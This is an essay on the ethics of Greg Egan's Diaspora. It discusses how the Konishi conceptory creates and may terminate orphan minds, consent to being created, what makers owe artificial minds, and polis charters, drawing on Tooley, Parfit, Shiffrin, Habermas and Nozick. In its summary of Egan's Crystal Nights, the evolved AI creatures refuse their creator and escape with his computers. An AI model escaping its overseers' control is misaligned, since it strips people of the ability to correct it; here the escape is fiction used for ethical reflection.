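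In that time the orphan seems to develop feelings as well as thoughts. It gets bored with a scene in the library and frustrated when it can't guess where Blanca will appear next. Some of this language may be figurative, since Egan also attributes a "scream of boredom" to a feedback detector. But the orphan can also say what it wants. When Blanca invites it to watch the asteroid, it answers, "No! Play with me!" If the conceptory had found a fault at that moment, it would have been free to end the orphan.

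Many philosophers think that a being matters morally if it can feel. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) defines a sentient being as one with conscious states that feel good or bad. The paper suggests that if states feel good or bad because they evaluate something, many conscious AI agents would probably be sentient, since acting tends to involve evaluating. The orphan would then count as sentient well before its 5,023rd check. The paper leaves open whether destroying an AI that matters morally is comparable to killing an animal.

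Egan discussed a similar case in *The Dust Theory*, a page of questions and answers about *Permutation City* that he posted in 2007. He said he regretted treating the evolution of intelligent life inside a computer so uncritically. He wrote that to breed, assess and kill millions of sentient programs "would be an abomination", and that an AI created this way would have every right to despise its creators.

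The conceptory also creates minds, assesses them and kills those that fail. Konishi makes very few orphans, and it doesn't make its psychoblasts compete to survive. But it also grows its citizens' children from seeds, and chapter 1 doesn't say how many psychoblasts the conceptory has ended. If sentience is what matters, ending each one that had begun to feel needs a justification.

### Tooley's argument

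The best-known defence of a line like Konishi's comes from the debate over abortion. In *Abortion and Infanticide*, Tooley (1972) argued that a being has a serious right to life only if it has the concept of a self as a continuing subject of experiences and believes that it is such a self.

Tooley began by proposing that you have a right to something if you are a conscious being, you are capable of wanting it, and other people would have a duty, other things being equal, not to deprive you of it if you did want it. He argued that the right to life protects the continued existence of a mind. To show this, he imagined a technology that completely reprogrammed an adult's brain with new memories, beliefs and personality. The body would survive, but most people would say that someone had been destroyed.

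You have to understand something to want it to be true, so a being with no concept of itself can't want to go on existing. On Tooley's account, it therefore has no right to go on existing. He accepted that this applies to newborns, and suggested allowing infanticide for perhaps a week after birth until psychologists could establish when a sense of self begins.

The orphan at half a megatau fits his description closely. It doesn't know that it exists, and its expectations reach only a few seconds ahead, so it can't want to be alive tomorrow, though it may want to see the lion again.

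Tooley would still give the young orphan some protection. He thought a newborn kitten has a right not to be tortured, even though it has no serious right to life, because wanting a pain to stop doesn't require an idea of a self. By the same reasoning, the conceptory may end the orphan painlessly but may not let it suffer. If a fault is causing the orphan pain, the conceptory has a reason to end it quickly.

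One objection is that the orphan will become a person if nobody interferes. Tooley replied by imagining an injection that would make a kitten grow up with a human mind. He argued that it would not be seriously wrong to withhold the injection and kill the kitten instead. If so, he reasoned, it would not be seriously wrong to stop the process after an accidental injection either, as long as the kitten had not yet acquired the properties that give it a right to life. Applied to Konishi, this argument would make ending a psychoblast no worse than never planting the seed.

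This last step relies on a principle that Tooley limited to processes whose only morally significant outcome comes at the end. An orphan's growth may not be such a process. If its boredom and delight matter in themselves, something morally significant has already happened by the time the conceptory intervenes, and ending the orphan is not the same as leaving the seed unplanted.

Tooley's conclusion about babies is also much harsher than most people can accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, the usual view is that infants and severely impaired people have full moral status, but no existing account justifies this without giving the same status to most animals. So babies are a serious problem for a self-awareness test, but rival theories have trouble with them too.

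Konishi differs from Tooley in that a mind needs self-awareness to become a citizen but not to remain one. Tooley recognised that people keep their rights while they are asleep, temporarily depressed or indoctrinated, but only if they still have the concepts they would need to want what the right protects. A citizen whose madness had permanently destroyed vis sense of self would fail that condition. On Tooley's view, ve would no longer have a right to life, and a neighbour could kill ver to end vis pain. Konishi's operating system would still keep the neighbour out.

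The polis in effect treats a citizen as refusing any interference ve hasn't agreed to, even if ve can no longer want anything. If it treated psychoblasts the same way, the conceptory could not terminate them, since none has ever agreed to die.

### The best reply for Konishi

A defender of Konishi could say that the test determines when a new mind gets control of itself, and that this control is useful only to a mind that can make decisions about itself. If the orphan received its keys at half a megatau, nobody could repair it without its consent, and it would not know how to give it. It would start life in the same position as the mad citizen. Self-awareness is therefore a sensible point to make the boundary absolute.

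Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, offer some support for requiring more for full rights than for basic concern. They argue that an AI could be a person without being sentient, and that persons are owed more than beings that are merely sentient. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, they base personhood on the capacities to have a sense of justice and to form and pursue an idea of a good life. Both capacities have to persist over time, so a program that ran for only a few minutes could hardly be a person, though it might be sentient. By this standard even Konishi's test may be too easy, because Yatima shows little sign of either capacity when becoming a citizen.

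I think the reply justifies withholding the keys, but not leaving the psychoblast without any protection. Parents can authorise surgery on a baby too young to consent, but that doesn't entitle them to have the baby killed. Konishi could similarly let the conceptory repair a conscious psychoblast without permission while restricting the conceptory's power to end one.

### Protection by degrees

Recent work on moral status mostly favours a more gradual approach than Konishi's single line. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues that wherever we draw such a line, we can't justify putting it there rather than slightly lower. It proposes keeping thresholds but having each one bring only a moderate change in status. In Konishi, crossing the line takes a mind from no guaranteed protection to an absolute veto.

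A defender of Konishi might answer that self-awareness arrives all at once, as it more or less did for Yatima. But much of what makes death a loss to Yatima had built up gradually before the 5,023rd check, including vis memories, vis friendships and vis wish to keep playing.

Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, would replace the single test with a profile. They divide a self into four components: treating some thoughts and actions as one's own, remembering one's past, having a model of what one is like, and having lasting goals. Each comes in degrees and counts only if changing it would change what the system does. They write that "no single threshold applies" and oppose combining the results into one score because a single score would encourage people to draw a moral line without good grounds.

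At half a megatau, the orphan would score low on every measure. By the time it flies in front of the asteroid, it remembers Blanca's games, tracks a figure called Yatima and is trying to change what other people believe. The conceptory doesn't classify it as a citizen at either point, because it still doesn't meet at least one criterion.

Yoshizawa and Kanai don't claim to have shown that such systems have full moral status, which they acknowledge may require sentience. While this remains uncertain, they recommend precautions in proportion to the evidence. A simple one is to save the contents of a self before deleting it.

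The conceptory could pause a damaged psychoblast instead of ending it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), which considers what rights a future treaty might give to AI persons, argues that suspending a system is not the same as deleting it, provided its state is fully preserved. Unlike a human prisoner, who experiences detention and loses part of a lifetime to it, a suspended mind need not experience anything, and in a polis it need not age.

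The conceptory can already halt a psychoblast, since it halts Yatima to install the keys. It could keep a damaged psychoblast halted until it had learned to repair the fault without replacing most of the mind. With so few orphans to learn from, that might take centuries or never happen. But the psychoblast would not suffer while halted, and the conceptory would not have to let a damaged mind become a citizen or destroy a conscious one.

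## Can anyone consent to being created?

Nobody in Konishi agreed to exist, any more than a flesher did. Inoshiro, who boasts to Yatima of having "five parents, and five part-siblings", was created because those parents wanted a child. Yatima has no parents or siblings, and Konishi made Yatima largely to find out what a thousand untried instruction codes would do.

Egan explains in his opening paragraph that the conceptory's main job is to help citizens have children. A child's seed partly copies its parents, partly follows their wishes and partly depends on chance. Every teratau or so (a few decades), the conceptory instead makes an orphan, with random traits as well as the untried codes.

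Egan calls every orphan an explorer, then writes that "every orphan was the uncharted territory itself". An explorer can refuse to go, but nobody can ask an orphan for consent beforehand, because the experiment creates the person it is performed on.

### Why Konishi takes the risk

The novel's defence is that the alternatives are worse. Konishi would risk stagnation if it never tried new codes, and would endanger every child if it tried them carelessly, so the conceptory tries them in one mind at a time and watches closely. No adult can volunteer instead, because the codes act while a mind is growing and can only be tested on the person they help to make.

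Fleshers run a similar experiment whenever they have children. A human baby has roughly 70 mutations that neither parent had, in a genome about as long as a Konishi seed. Creating an orphan is a bigger gamble of the same kind, with about fourteen times as many changes, and the main difference is that someone in Konishi decided to take it.

Egan states the danger of stagnation without showing what a stagnant Konishi would look like, so it is hard to tell how bad it would be. Konishi would not run out of new people. Even if the seed had only a thousand trait fields with two safe codes each, they would allow 2^1000 combinations, or about 10^301. But the polis might run out of new kinds of people, since mixing the old codes may never produce a talent that none of them supports, and that would be a real loss. Still, grown citizens can change themselves and talk to people from other polises that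 build minds differently.

Konishi also gives its riskiest codes to the only minds that have no parents to speak for them. Doctors once experimented on children in orphanages, partly because no parent was there to object. American rules for research on children, by contrast, now require an independent advocate for any ward of the state who takes part in a study that carries more than minimal risk and offers the child no direct benefit.

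It could spread the codes among ordinary children instead, with one in each seed and the parents' agreement. Suppose that each new code has a chance r of ruining a mind, and that the codes act independently, which is a simplification. An orphan's risk is then

1 − (1 − r)^1000.

If r is one in 100,000, the orphan's risk is about 1%, while a thousand children given one new code each would face a risk of 0.001% apiece. The expected number of ruined minds is nearly the same either way. If r is one in 1,000, the orphan's risk rises to 63%, and spreading the codes would ruin one child on average. So using orphans spares minds only when the codes are dangerous, and then the orphan probably comes to harm. Spreading the codes would also give clearer results, because if a child went wrong, there would be only one new code to suspect. On the other hand, orphans show how new codes work together, and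 Konishi might struggle to find a thousand willing families.

### Could Yatima have had a safer start?

If Yatima complained about the risk taken in creating ver, a citizen might reply that Yatima could not have had a safer life, because any other seed would have grown into someone else.

The best-known account of this difficulty is Parfit's *The Non-Identity Problem* (1984), an extract from his book *Reasons and Persons*. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Parfit imagined a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a baby. Because she is so young, she gives her son a bad start, though his life is still worth living. Most people think she should have waited, and the natural reason to give is that waiting would have been better for her child. But if she had waited, this boy would never have existed,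 so her decision was not worse for him.

The same reasoning seems to fit Yatima even better, since a thousand random choices would almost never come out the same way twice. But Konishi's method allows an alternative that human reproduction does not. The conceptory sets the trait fields first, then picks random codes for the untried fields. Before that second step, it could have filled each remaining field with the one code known to be safe there. The resulting seed would have shared at least 999,999,000 of its billion codes with Yatima's.

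Konishi's excuse depends on whether the safe mind would have been Yatima, which the novel does not settle. On what Parfit calls the Origin View, a person could only have grown from the pair of cells they did grow from. If a doctor edits a few genes in a fertilised egg, the pair of cells stays the same, so the edited child is the same person with different genes. If changing a seed is like editing an embryo, the safe mind would have been Yatima, and Konishi exposed ver to a danger ve could have avoided. If a seed is simply its exact string of codes, the safe mind would have been someone else. Egan describes the influence of the random codes spreading from network to network, so the safe mind might have had quite a different character. That alone would not make it someone else, since a flesher raised in another country might also have had a different character and still been the same person.

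A better version of the excuse is that Konishi makes orphans to test codes and would not otherwise have made this one. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who agree, for money, to have a child they would not otherwise have had and hand it over as a slave. The slave's life may be worth living, but few people would excuse the couple on those grounds. James Woodward made a similar point about an airline that refuses to carry a man because of his race. The plane crashes, so the refusal saves his life, but the airline has still wronged him. If Kavka and Woodward are right, Konishi could wrong an orphan by using ver, even if the orphan has a good life and could have had no other.

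According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, most philosophers instead give up the intuition that what is bad must be bad for someone. Parfit proposed that if the same number of people would ever live in either of two outcomes, the worse outcome is the one whose people are worse off, even if they are different people. By this principle, the girl should wait. Likewise, if we consider only the next mind the conceptory makes, the conceptory should leave out the untried codes. But the principle covers everyone who will ever live, so Konishi can answer that what it learns from one orphan will improve the lives of many later citizens.

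This answer is hard to reconcile with the excuse that Yatima would not otherwise have existed. Parfit also imagined a community that uses up its resources and leaves its descendants poorer. Over the centuries, the policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, until no one alive would have existed without it. Life is worse as a result, but the policy has not made any of them worse off. Similarly, the citizens of a stagnant Konishi would have grown from different seeds than those of a livelier one, so none of them could complain that ve would have been better off there. If Konishi dismisses Yatima's complaint on these grounds, it has to dismiss theirs too, and then it loses most of its reason for making orphans. The only reason left is that citizens already alive might like more varied company.

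The excuse works only for lives worth living, so it doesn't justify creating an orphan who goes mad after becoming a citizen and suffers for tens of thousands of subjective years.

### Risk without permission

Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher of law, avoids Parfit's problem by not comparing existence with anything. In a 1999 paper, she treated harms as conditions that are bad in themselves, such as pain, disability, serious loss and death. We may impose a harm on people without their consent to save them from a greater one. Someone may break a drowning woman's arm to pull her out of the water, but not to give her a supernormal memory or twenty extra IQ points, even if she would be better off overall.

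*The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism* (Singh, 2018) retells Shiffrin's best-known example. A rich man wants to share his fortune with the people of a nearby island, who do not need it. He can only deliver the gold by dropping it from a plane. He takes great care, and most of the islanders are delighted, but one cube breaks a man's arm. The gold may do the victim more good than the injury did him harm, but the rich man still had no right to take that risk with him. Parents do something similar when they give a child benefits it did not ask for along with burdens it cannot avoid. They cannot be rescuing the child from anything, because a child who does not exist yet is in no danger.

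The argument is weaker in Konishi than on Earth. A citizen does not age or catch diseases, can edit vis own mind, and may choose to die. Singh's version of the principle concerns harms that are serious, long-lasting and impossible to escape without great sacrifice. A healthy citizen faces few of these, though an orphan whose new codes fail after ve gets vis keys faces all of them. So the case against making Yatima depends almost entirely on the risk that vis new codes would fail in this way, which they did not.

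The case against Konishi is also stronger than the case against the rich man, who at least meant the gold for the people below. Konishi is more like a man who drops one cube to learn where he can safely drop the rest.

The obvious reply is that Yatima would have agreed to all this if anyone could have asked. Doctors rely on the same idea when they operate on an unconscious patient. Singh answers that doctors may assume the patient's consent because the operation prevents something worse. When we restrict people for their own good, the harm is usually slight or the aim is to protect them, so these cases do not show that we may assume consent to serious harm in return for a mere benefit. A critic might say that a whole life is too important to count as a mere benefit like the gold. Even so, the untried codes are not what makes Yatima's life worth having, and as far as anyone knew when they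 were chosen at random, they were only a danger.

Shiffrin thought it wrong to have children without a commitment to share or relieve whatever burdens the child has to bear, but she did not conclude that having children is always wrong. Singh doubts that a promise to help later can make it permissible to cause the harm now. Even if Shiffrin is right, Konishi may not meet her condition. Inoshiro's five parents could have made this commitment, but in chapter 1 nobody has made such a commitment to Yatima. When the orphan first turns up in the square, several citizens say hello and turn away. Gabriel says that Inoshiro ought to welcome it. Inoshiro soon gets bored and says, "Let someone else baby-sit it!" Blanca and Gabriel teach the orphan because they happen to be kind.

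Konishi could easily improve on this by finding adoptive parents before planting the seed. The parents would have no say over the codes, so the test would go ahead as before, but someone would have promised to look after the resulting mind.

### Designed children and random ones

Choosing a child's character raises a different worry, even if the child is safe. In *The Future of Human Nature* (English edition 2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that we should not select a child's genes except to prevent serious disease. A girl whose parents had chosen her genes for musical talent could never be sure how far her ambitions were her own. New Humanist's *getting better all the time* quotes his claim that such a person cannot feel like "the undivided author of his own life".

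Habermas knew that parents shape their children in other ways, but a teenager can challenge her upbringing by arguing with her parents or giving up the piano. She can't reject her genes in the same way. The designer denies the designed "the right to endorse or repudiate their project", as Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?* puts it. Habermas thought genetic design would also damage relations between people. Children start out dependent on their parents and normally become their equals, but a designed child might always feel like somebody's product.

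A piece in *New Humanist* replies to Habermas that we all inherit bodies and a world shaped by earlier people's decisions, and that this doesn't make us less free. A *Metapsychology* review of his book *The Future of Human Nature* argues that if we may presume a child's consent to avoiding disease, we may equally presume consent to a better memory, which is useful whatever the child decides to do. Others accuse Habermas of exaggerating what genes can do. Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, defends him against this charge, arguing that his critics wrongly treat his argument as one about cause and effect.

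In Konishi, parents can select a temperament because the conceptory has mapped what the trait codes do. Experience still matters, but a child of five parents has better reason than any flesher to wonder whose tastes ve has. Habermas objected to choices the child could not reverse, but a Konishi citizen can reprogram vis own mind. If ve dislikes the love of music that vis parents gave ver, ve can remove it. His objection still applies only if they also gave ver a temperament that makes ver unlikely to want to remove it.

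Yatima does not have this problem, because nobody chose vis curiosity or vis taste in icons, and nobody is waiting to see whether ve lives up to a plan. When Inoshiro asks how the new arrival will get a name, Blanca answers, "Orphans name themselves." If being the author of your life means that no one else chose your initial traits, Yatima has a better claim to it than Inoshiro.

Someone did decide to create the orphan, though, and had a use for ver. Habermas also objected to treating a future person as a means to other people's ends, and by that standard an orphan may be worse off than a child whose parents wanted it for its own sake. Volunteers in medical research can usually withdraw, but by the time Yatima can refuse anything, the conceptory has already studied the effects of vis codes for 5,023 iterations, and ve cannot withdraw the results. The Metapsychology reviewer's argument would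 not help either. It may be reasonable to presume that a child would want a better memory, but nobody can presume consent to a change whose effects are unknown.

So random codes address Habermas's worry about authorship but not his worry about use. Konishi could address both by choosing traits at random from codes known to be safe and never trying new ones. The random choice keeps other people's wishes out of an orphan's character, and only the untried codes make ver an experiment. The conceptory could create citizens this way with or without parents.

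### What makers owe the minds they make

Philosophers have asked much the same questions about artificial minds. In "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" (2014), Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. Konishi follows this rule. Yatima gets the same keys as Inoshiro, and nobody in chapter 1 suggests that an orphan should count for less. Bostrom and Yudkowsky added that creators may still have special duties to the minds they create, much as parents have to their children. Yatima's creator is a non-sentient program, so any such duties presumably fall on the citizens who instruct it.

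Bradley and Saad compare human parents with the company that builds Emma, their imaginary brain emulation. The company makes her to be useful, can foresee that it will harm her, and knows that the harm will mostly not be for her benefit. Parents may love a child for its own sake, and raising it may help make their own lives worthwhile. Neither a company nor the conceptory has a life to enrich this way. Konishi also makes its orphans to be useful, but it does not plan to hurt them, and its use for them ends when they become citizens, so Yatima owes the polis no work after that.

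If the polis did want something from Yatima, it might argue that ve owed it vis life. In 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza rejected this argument using the example of a robot as intelligent as a human. Its owner decides to scrap it because he would rather spend the money for its upkeep on a magazine subscription. When the robot protests, he says it should be grateful for the time it has had. They argued that creating such a being gives the owner more responsibility for it than he has for a stranger.

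The owner could avoid the protest by building a robot that did not mind. In a later paper, Schwitzgebel and Garza imagined a conscious probe designed to want to die on a scientific mission into the Sun. They thought the probe's cheerful consent made things worse. They proposed that anyone who builds an AI with a moral status like ours should give it a proper sense of its own worth and the freedom to form values its makers do not share. In "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society" (2022), Bostrom and Carl Shulman warned that informed consent is not enough to protect a digital mind engineered to give it.

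If Yatima, an orphan, says that ve is glad to exist, that would be better evidence than the same statement from a child whose parents had selected for contentment, because nobody chose vis codes to make ver say so. The evidence is not perfect, because the conceptory stops growing any orphan that shows signs of damage, and those orphans can never say whether they are glad to exist. It also draws traits from codes already classified as harmless, and a code might not be classified that way if it made people wish they had never been born.

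*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that any sentient digital mind should, at a minimum, be able to express its interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons and say if it wants to leave its situation. A Konishi citizen can do all three. The orphan cannot for most of its growth, because its words reach no one until the output navigator starts working. If the new codes were making it miserable during that time, it could not tell anyone, and the conceptory would detect the misery only if it looked like a fault.

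Consent can also matter after a successful test. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) concerns Cade, an AI system that the paper calls "ver", as Egan does his citizens. It lists consent to making duplicates or similar beings among the questions that builders should consider. Yatima did well, so the conceptory can presumably offer some of vis thousand codes to parents. In chapter 1 nobody asks whether ve minds, although ve now exists and could answer. Failing to ask seems a minor wrong compared with the original risk, since fleshers do not own the genes they share with their cousins either.

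### *Crystal Nights*

In Egan's *Permutation City*, characters let intelligent life evolve inside the Autoverse, a simulated world with a simple chemistry. In his 2007 answers about the book, Egan wrote that anyone who really did this would have to be "utterly morally bankrupt", because getting from microbes to intelligence would require billions of sentient creatures to struggle, suffer and die. He added that the fact that our ancestors went through this gives us no right to put anyone else through it.

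The following year, Egan turned this judgement into a story, *Crystal Nights* (Egan, 2008). Daniel Cliff, a billionaire with a computer far faster than anyone else's, wants to evolve a conscious AI before his rivals can. He offers the job to Julie Dehghani, the best researcher in the field, who asks what right they have to inflict so much suffering. Daniel replies that she is surely grateful to exist, despite what her ancestors endured. Julie agrees, but points out that nobody inflicted that suffering on purpose, and that people could not have come to exist any other way. When Daniel says that she could take "palliative measures", she asks him to call her a taxi. As she leaves, he promises that his creatures will be happy and grateful, because he can select for those traits.

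Daniel goes ahead with a less scrupulous assistant. His creatures, the Phites, look like crabs and live in a simulated world called Sapphire. When two groups show promise, the assistant instantly erases ten million others. To push the survivors towards language, the two men blight their crops, and hundreds of millions of tribes starve. Daniel tells himself that the Phites do not feel much. When they begin to talk, he finds the word "grief" in a list of their topics and orders an end to death. He has no room for a growing population, so he also ends birth, and the Phites keep trying to shape children who never come to life.

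Eventually Daniel reveals himself to a Phite called Primo, who complains that if Daniel had waited for a better computer, "our lives would not have been so hard". Primo is making the mistake that Parfit found in the case of the 14-year-old girl. If Daniel had waited, he would have evolved different creatures, and Primo would not have been among them. Primo also asks why Daniel does not stop time in Sapphire now and restart it when the new machine is ready. Parfit's problem does not apply to this complaint, because Primo already exists and Daniel is choosing how to treat him. Daniel admits that he needs the Phites to build the machine, and ends by asking, "I gave you life. How can you refuse me?" The Phites refuse and escape into a universe of their own, taking his computers with them.

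Not every reader accepted that the Phites could suffer. In the discussion below Vector's *BSFA nominee*, a round-up of reviews of the story, a reader named Abigail argued that pain exists to steer animals that cannot calculate what is good for them, and that a program has no need of it because it can check its score. Others replied that the Phites are simulated animals that evolved and that live or die by the physics of their world, not programs that keep score. The orphan falls somewhere between the two, because the founders of Konishi wrote the language that builds its drives but copied the general plan from animals that evolved.

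Egan's 2007 judgement does not condemn the conceptory outright. The conceptory did not have to evolve a mind from microbes, because the first seeds came from human DNA and the suffering involved in evolution had already happened. It makes an orphan only once every few decades and gives those who succeed complete control over their own minds. It also starves no one, whereas Daniel keeps even his immortal Phites hungry so that they will go on inventing things. But Julie's objection still applies on a smaller scale, because the citizens of Konishi take the risk on purpose when they know they could make people without the untried codes.

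Egan's remarks about cloning imply a stronger criticism of Konishi than anything he wrote about evolution. In July 1998, less than a year after *Diaspora* came out, he told Pavón that human cloning ought to be illegal. He thought cloning was pointless, an objection that doesn't apply to testing new codes. But he also objected that many attempts would fail and that no one could predict "what medical complications the clones might face later in life". The conceptory can't predict this for an orphan either, and if the complications come after citizenship, the orphan may be too ill to consent to treatment. By that standard, Konishi should have stopped making orphans until it could foresee what the codes would do.

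## What do polis charters decide, and what do they leave open?

A polis charter states the polis's aims, its philosophy, and its attitude to other polises and the physical world. It resembles the rule of a monastic order more than a national constitution. A citizen ought to heed the charter of the polis where ve lives, but can move to another polis if ve comes to disagree with it.

Citizens need no food or land, so polises have little reason to disagree about the questions that divide political parties on Earth. They differ most over how much the physical world matters. Yee notes that some charters encourage introversion and activity within simulated worlds, while others promote continued contact with the physical one.

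### Four polises

Konishi's citizens care mostly about abstract mathematics and philosophy. They show each other icons but do not touch, because they regard simulated physical contact as a violation of autonomy. Presumably they think that someone who pushes you in a scape is deciding what happens to you next. The orphan in chapter 1 moves without momentum or friction, by changing the numbers that give its position. When it lands on top of Blanca during their game, it backs away, and the next time adjusts its jump to avoid a collision.

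Tangible bodies are normal in Carter-Zimmerman, the polis devoted to studying the physical universe. *Mammoth Books Presents Wang's Carpets* (Egan, 2012), a reissue of the story that became part of the novel, opens with a citizen named Paolo Venetti in a marble bath, waiting for the polis to copy him a thousand times. He wears "full traditional anatomy", which felt uncomfortable at first. He could relax instantly by decree, but he prefers to let the warm water relax him.

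A citizen can sample another polis's way of life before moving there. Inoshiro remains a citizen of Konishi but often visits Ashton-Laval, which is known for its art, and tries to interest Yatima in more avant-garde pursuits.

Citizens of Lokhande polis can watch the continents drift. If a continent moves 2.5 centimetres a year and a citizen sees it move a centimetre every second, each of vis seconds takes about five months. At that rate, the 910 years since the polises began counting time would have felt like 38 minutes to ver.

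A charter leaves many choices to the individual. Konishi is inward-looking, but Blanca and Gabriel, who befriend the orphan there, are both physicists, and nobody in chapter 1 objects when they go to watch the gleisners move an asteroid. Carter-Zimmerman's citizens choose how far to join in its great project. Paolo decided in advance which discoveries he wanted to wake for. Before agreeing to wake at a lifeless star system, he ran a model of himself to predict how he would feel, making sure that the model was not a thinking being. If a copy of the polis had arrived at such a system, more than half the population would have been missing, presumably because they had chosen not to wake there.

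Citizens in the story extend this courtesy only to one another. Paolo's courtyard contains lizards, birds and insects that perceive the scape from their own viewpoints, and Egan remarks that "no one had asked the lizards if they wanted to be cloned". He may mean this as a joke, but if any of the lizards can feel, they are being sent to a thousand stars without having been asked.

### Yatima leaves Konishi

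Yatima is a citizen of Konishi for more than twenty years, or up to seventeen thousand years of vis own time, before ve moves to Carter-Zimmerman. Konishi suits vis talents, since ve loves mathematics. Ve does not leave to escape danger either, because the polises' hardware can withstand cosmic radiation and survives the gamma-ray burst.

The burst changes Yatima's mind about what matters. LoPilato stresses Yatima's dismay that, after the fleshers die, many Konishi citizens turn away from biological life altogether and reprogram themselves to value only pleasure and solipsistic pursuits. Yatima has another reason to move to Carter-Zimmerman. Nobody had expected the neutron stars to collide for another seven million years, so terrible things can evidently happen without warning, and Carter-Zimmerman's citizens most want to know why. This second reason explains why Yatima chooses Carter-Zimmerman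 over any other outward-looking polis.

Chapter 1 hints at this move. When the laser strikes the asteroid, the image fills with tags that the orphan can't read, and the infotrope that drives its curiosity promises, "I will learn to understand them." The orphan had also learned about lions, planets and hungry children from Konishi's library, which is odd because the polis has little interest in the physical world.

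Yatima asks Inoshiro to come too. Inoshiro refuses because ve has installed an outlook that stops ver from caring about the physical world. Yatima is free to leave and no one has forced either of them, but ve loses vis oldest friend by going.

Departures may harm Konishi too. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that people who dislike how an organisation is changing can leave or complain. If leaving is easy, the people who care most may go first, leaving nobody to complain. Neither LoPilato's essay nor Egan's synopsis of the novel mentions Yatima trying to change Konishi before leaving it. Once ve has gone, the remaining citizens have one fewer reason to take an interest in the world outside.

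### The charter and the lock

Konishi's ban on altering a mind without consent is part of the polis's software rather than its charter. Egan describes the ban in chapter 1, where the word "charter" does not appear. The ban and the charter both concern how citizens treat each other, but nobody can ignore the ban, whereas a citizen who ignores a charter faces at most disapproval.

A Konishi citizen who shoves another in a scape goes against the local way of life, but ve has only sent some data, and the victim can leave the scape. If ve instead tries to edit the victim's mind so that the victim enjoys being shoved, the operating system blocks the edit.

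Chapter 1 attributes the built-in ban only to Konishi. Egan doesn't say how the polises that assemble their citizens from standard parts protect them afterwards. On becoming a citizen, Yatima is welcomed to both Konishi and the Coalition of Polises. This suggests that the polises recognise each other's citizens, which they could do without all having the same ban. Paolo's control over when he wakes suggests that Carter-Zimmerman respects consent too, but this could be enforced by software or be only a courtesy.

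Yatima should care whether Carter-Zimmerman has a lock of its own. In Konishi, vis mind runs on a virtual machine with a dozen layers of software beneath it, and the lock is in the lowest layer. When ve emigrates, vis mind and exoself can go with ver, but the lower layers belong to the new polis. Vis private key would still prove who ve was, but it would not keep anyone out of vis mind. If Carter-Zimmerman had no lock, ve would have only a promise that no one would get in, whereas in Konishi getting in is physically impossible.

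The lock doesn't guarantee that a citizen can leave, either. A polis could refuse to transmit someone to another polis without altering vis mind, so freedom to emigrate needs a separate guarantee. When the orphan looks into one polis after another in chapter 1, before it is a citizen, it is only fetching data, and its mind stays in the womb.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

The American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a similar scheme in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He doubted that any one society could be ideal for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Henry Ford, Thoreau and Moses. He also thought it "enormously unlikely" that anyone could design such a society in advance, even if one existed (quoted in Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick*, 2023).

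Nozick preferred to let people try many societies and keep the ones that worked. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick*, his conditions were that nobody may force or trick anyone into joining a community, everyone may leave, and no community may impose its vision on others. Within those limits, a community can be as strict as its members like, whether they want high taxes and generous welfare or something quite illiberal. A minimal state keeps the peace between communities and does little else.

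Konishi tests its instruction codes in much the same way, except that Nozick's experimenters are volunteers.

The two layers in Konishi also match a distinction Nozick drew later in life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he came to hold that a society may make only an "ethics of respect" compulsory, meaning roughly the duty not to interfere with others, and that individuals may choose whether to take up more demanding ideals. Konishi's lock enforces a large part of that duty, and its charter supplies the ideals.

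To tell whether a community was a utopia for its members, Nozick started from an imaginary case in which anyone can create a world, complete with inhabitants, by thinking of it, and the inhabitants can do the same. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can think of another stable world where they would rather live. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, explains how this carries over to real communities. If people stay when they could go anywhere, they must think their community the best available. This works only if nobody is coercing them and moving takes no money or effort, because otherwise they may be staying because they can't leave.

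By this standard, the polises do far better than countries. An emigrant has no house to sell and no language to learn, and can probably travel as a signal. But some difficulties remain. Yatima loses Inoshiro's company. A citizen who spent ten minutes in Lokhande, at the speed worked out above, would return to find that 240 years had passed outside, which a friend running at full speed would have experienced as 192,000 years. A citizen too mad to authorise treatment is presumably too mad to authorise a move, so staying in Konishi is no evidence that ve likes it there.

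Bader also considers only institutions, so a community can pass the test and still be miserable to live in if its members don't think different institutions would help.

### Born under a charter

Nozick's scheme is most convincing for adults who arrive with their own opinions, but Yatima did not choose Konishi. Blanca and Gabriel welcome ver without telling ver what the charter says or asking whether ve accepts it, and ve is too absorbed in vis new self-awareness to listen.

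Staying in a polis after being born there is weak evidence of consent. In 1748 David Hume compared people who stay in the country of their birth to a man carried onto a ship while asleep, who can't be said to accept the captain's authority just because he doesn't jump into the sea. Yatima, though, can move to other polises, and ve eventually does. Citizenship in Konishi looks much more like consent after seventeen thousand years in which leaving was easy than it did on the first day.

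People can use the exits only if they know about them. Nozick wrote that communities must somehow inform children of "the range of alternatives in the world", but Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* points out that he left open how. The essay opposes laws on schooling and would instead let badly educated children sue their parents or community leaders when they grow up. It argues that such cases would be rare because even an isolated community has to trade for food and medicine, so it must teach its children useful skills and will learn about the outside world in the process.

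That argument fails for a polis, which doesn't have to feed its citizens and could ignore its neighbours for centuries. Konishi meets Nozick's condition differently, by letting a growing mind bring in data from any forum in the Coalition. The orphan wanders through other polises before it speaks to anyone in its own. It spends most of its time on Konishi's own library, but a child who can look into every other community before becoming a citizen is better informed than any child on Earth.

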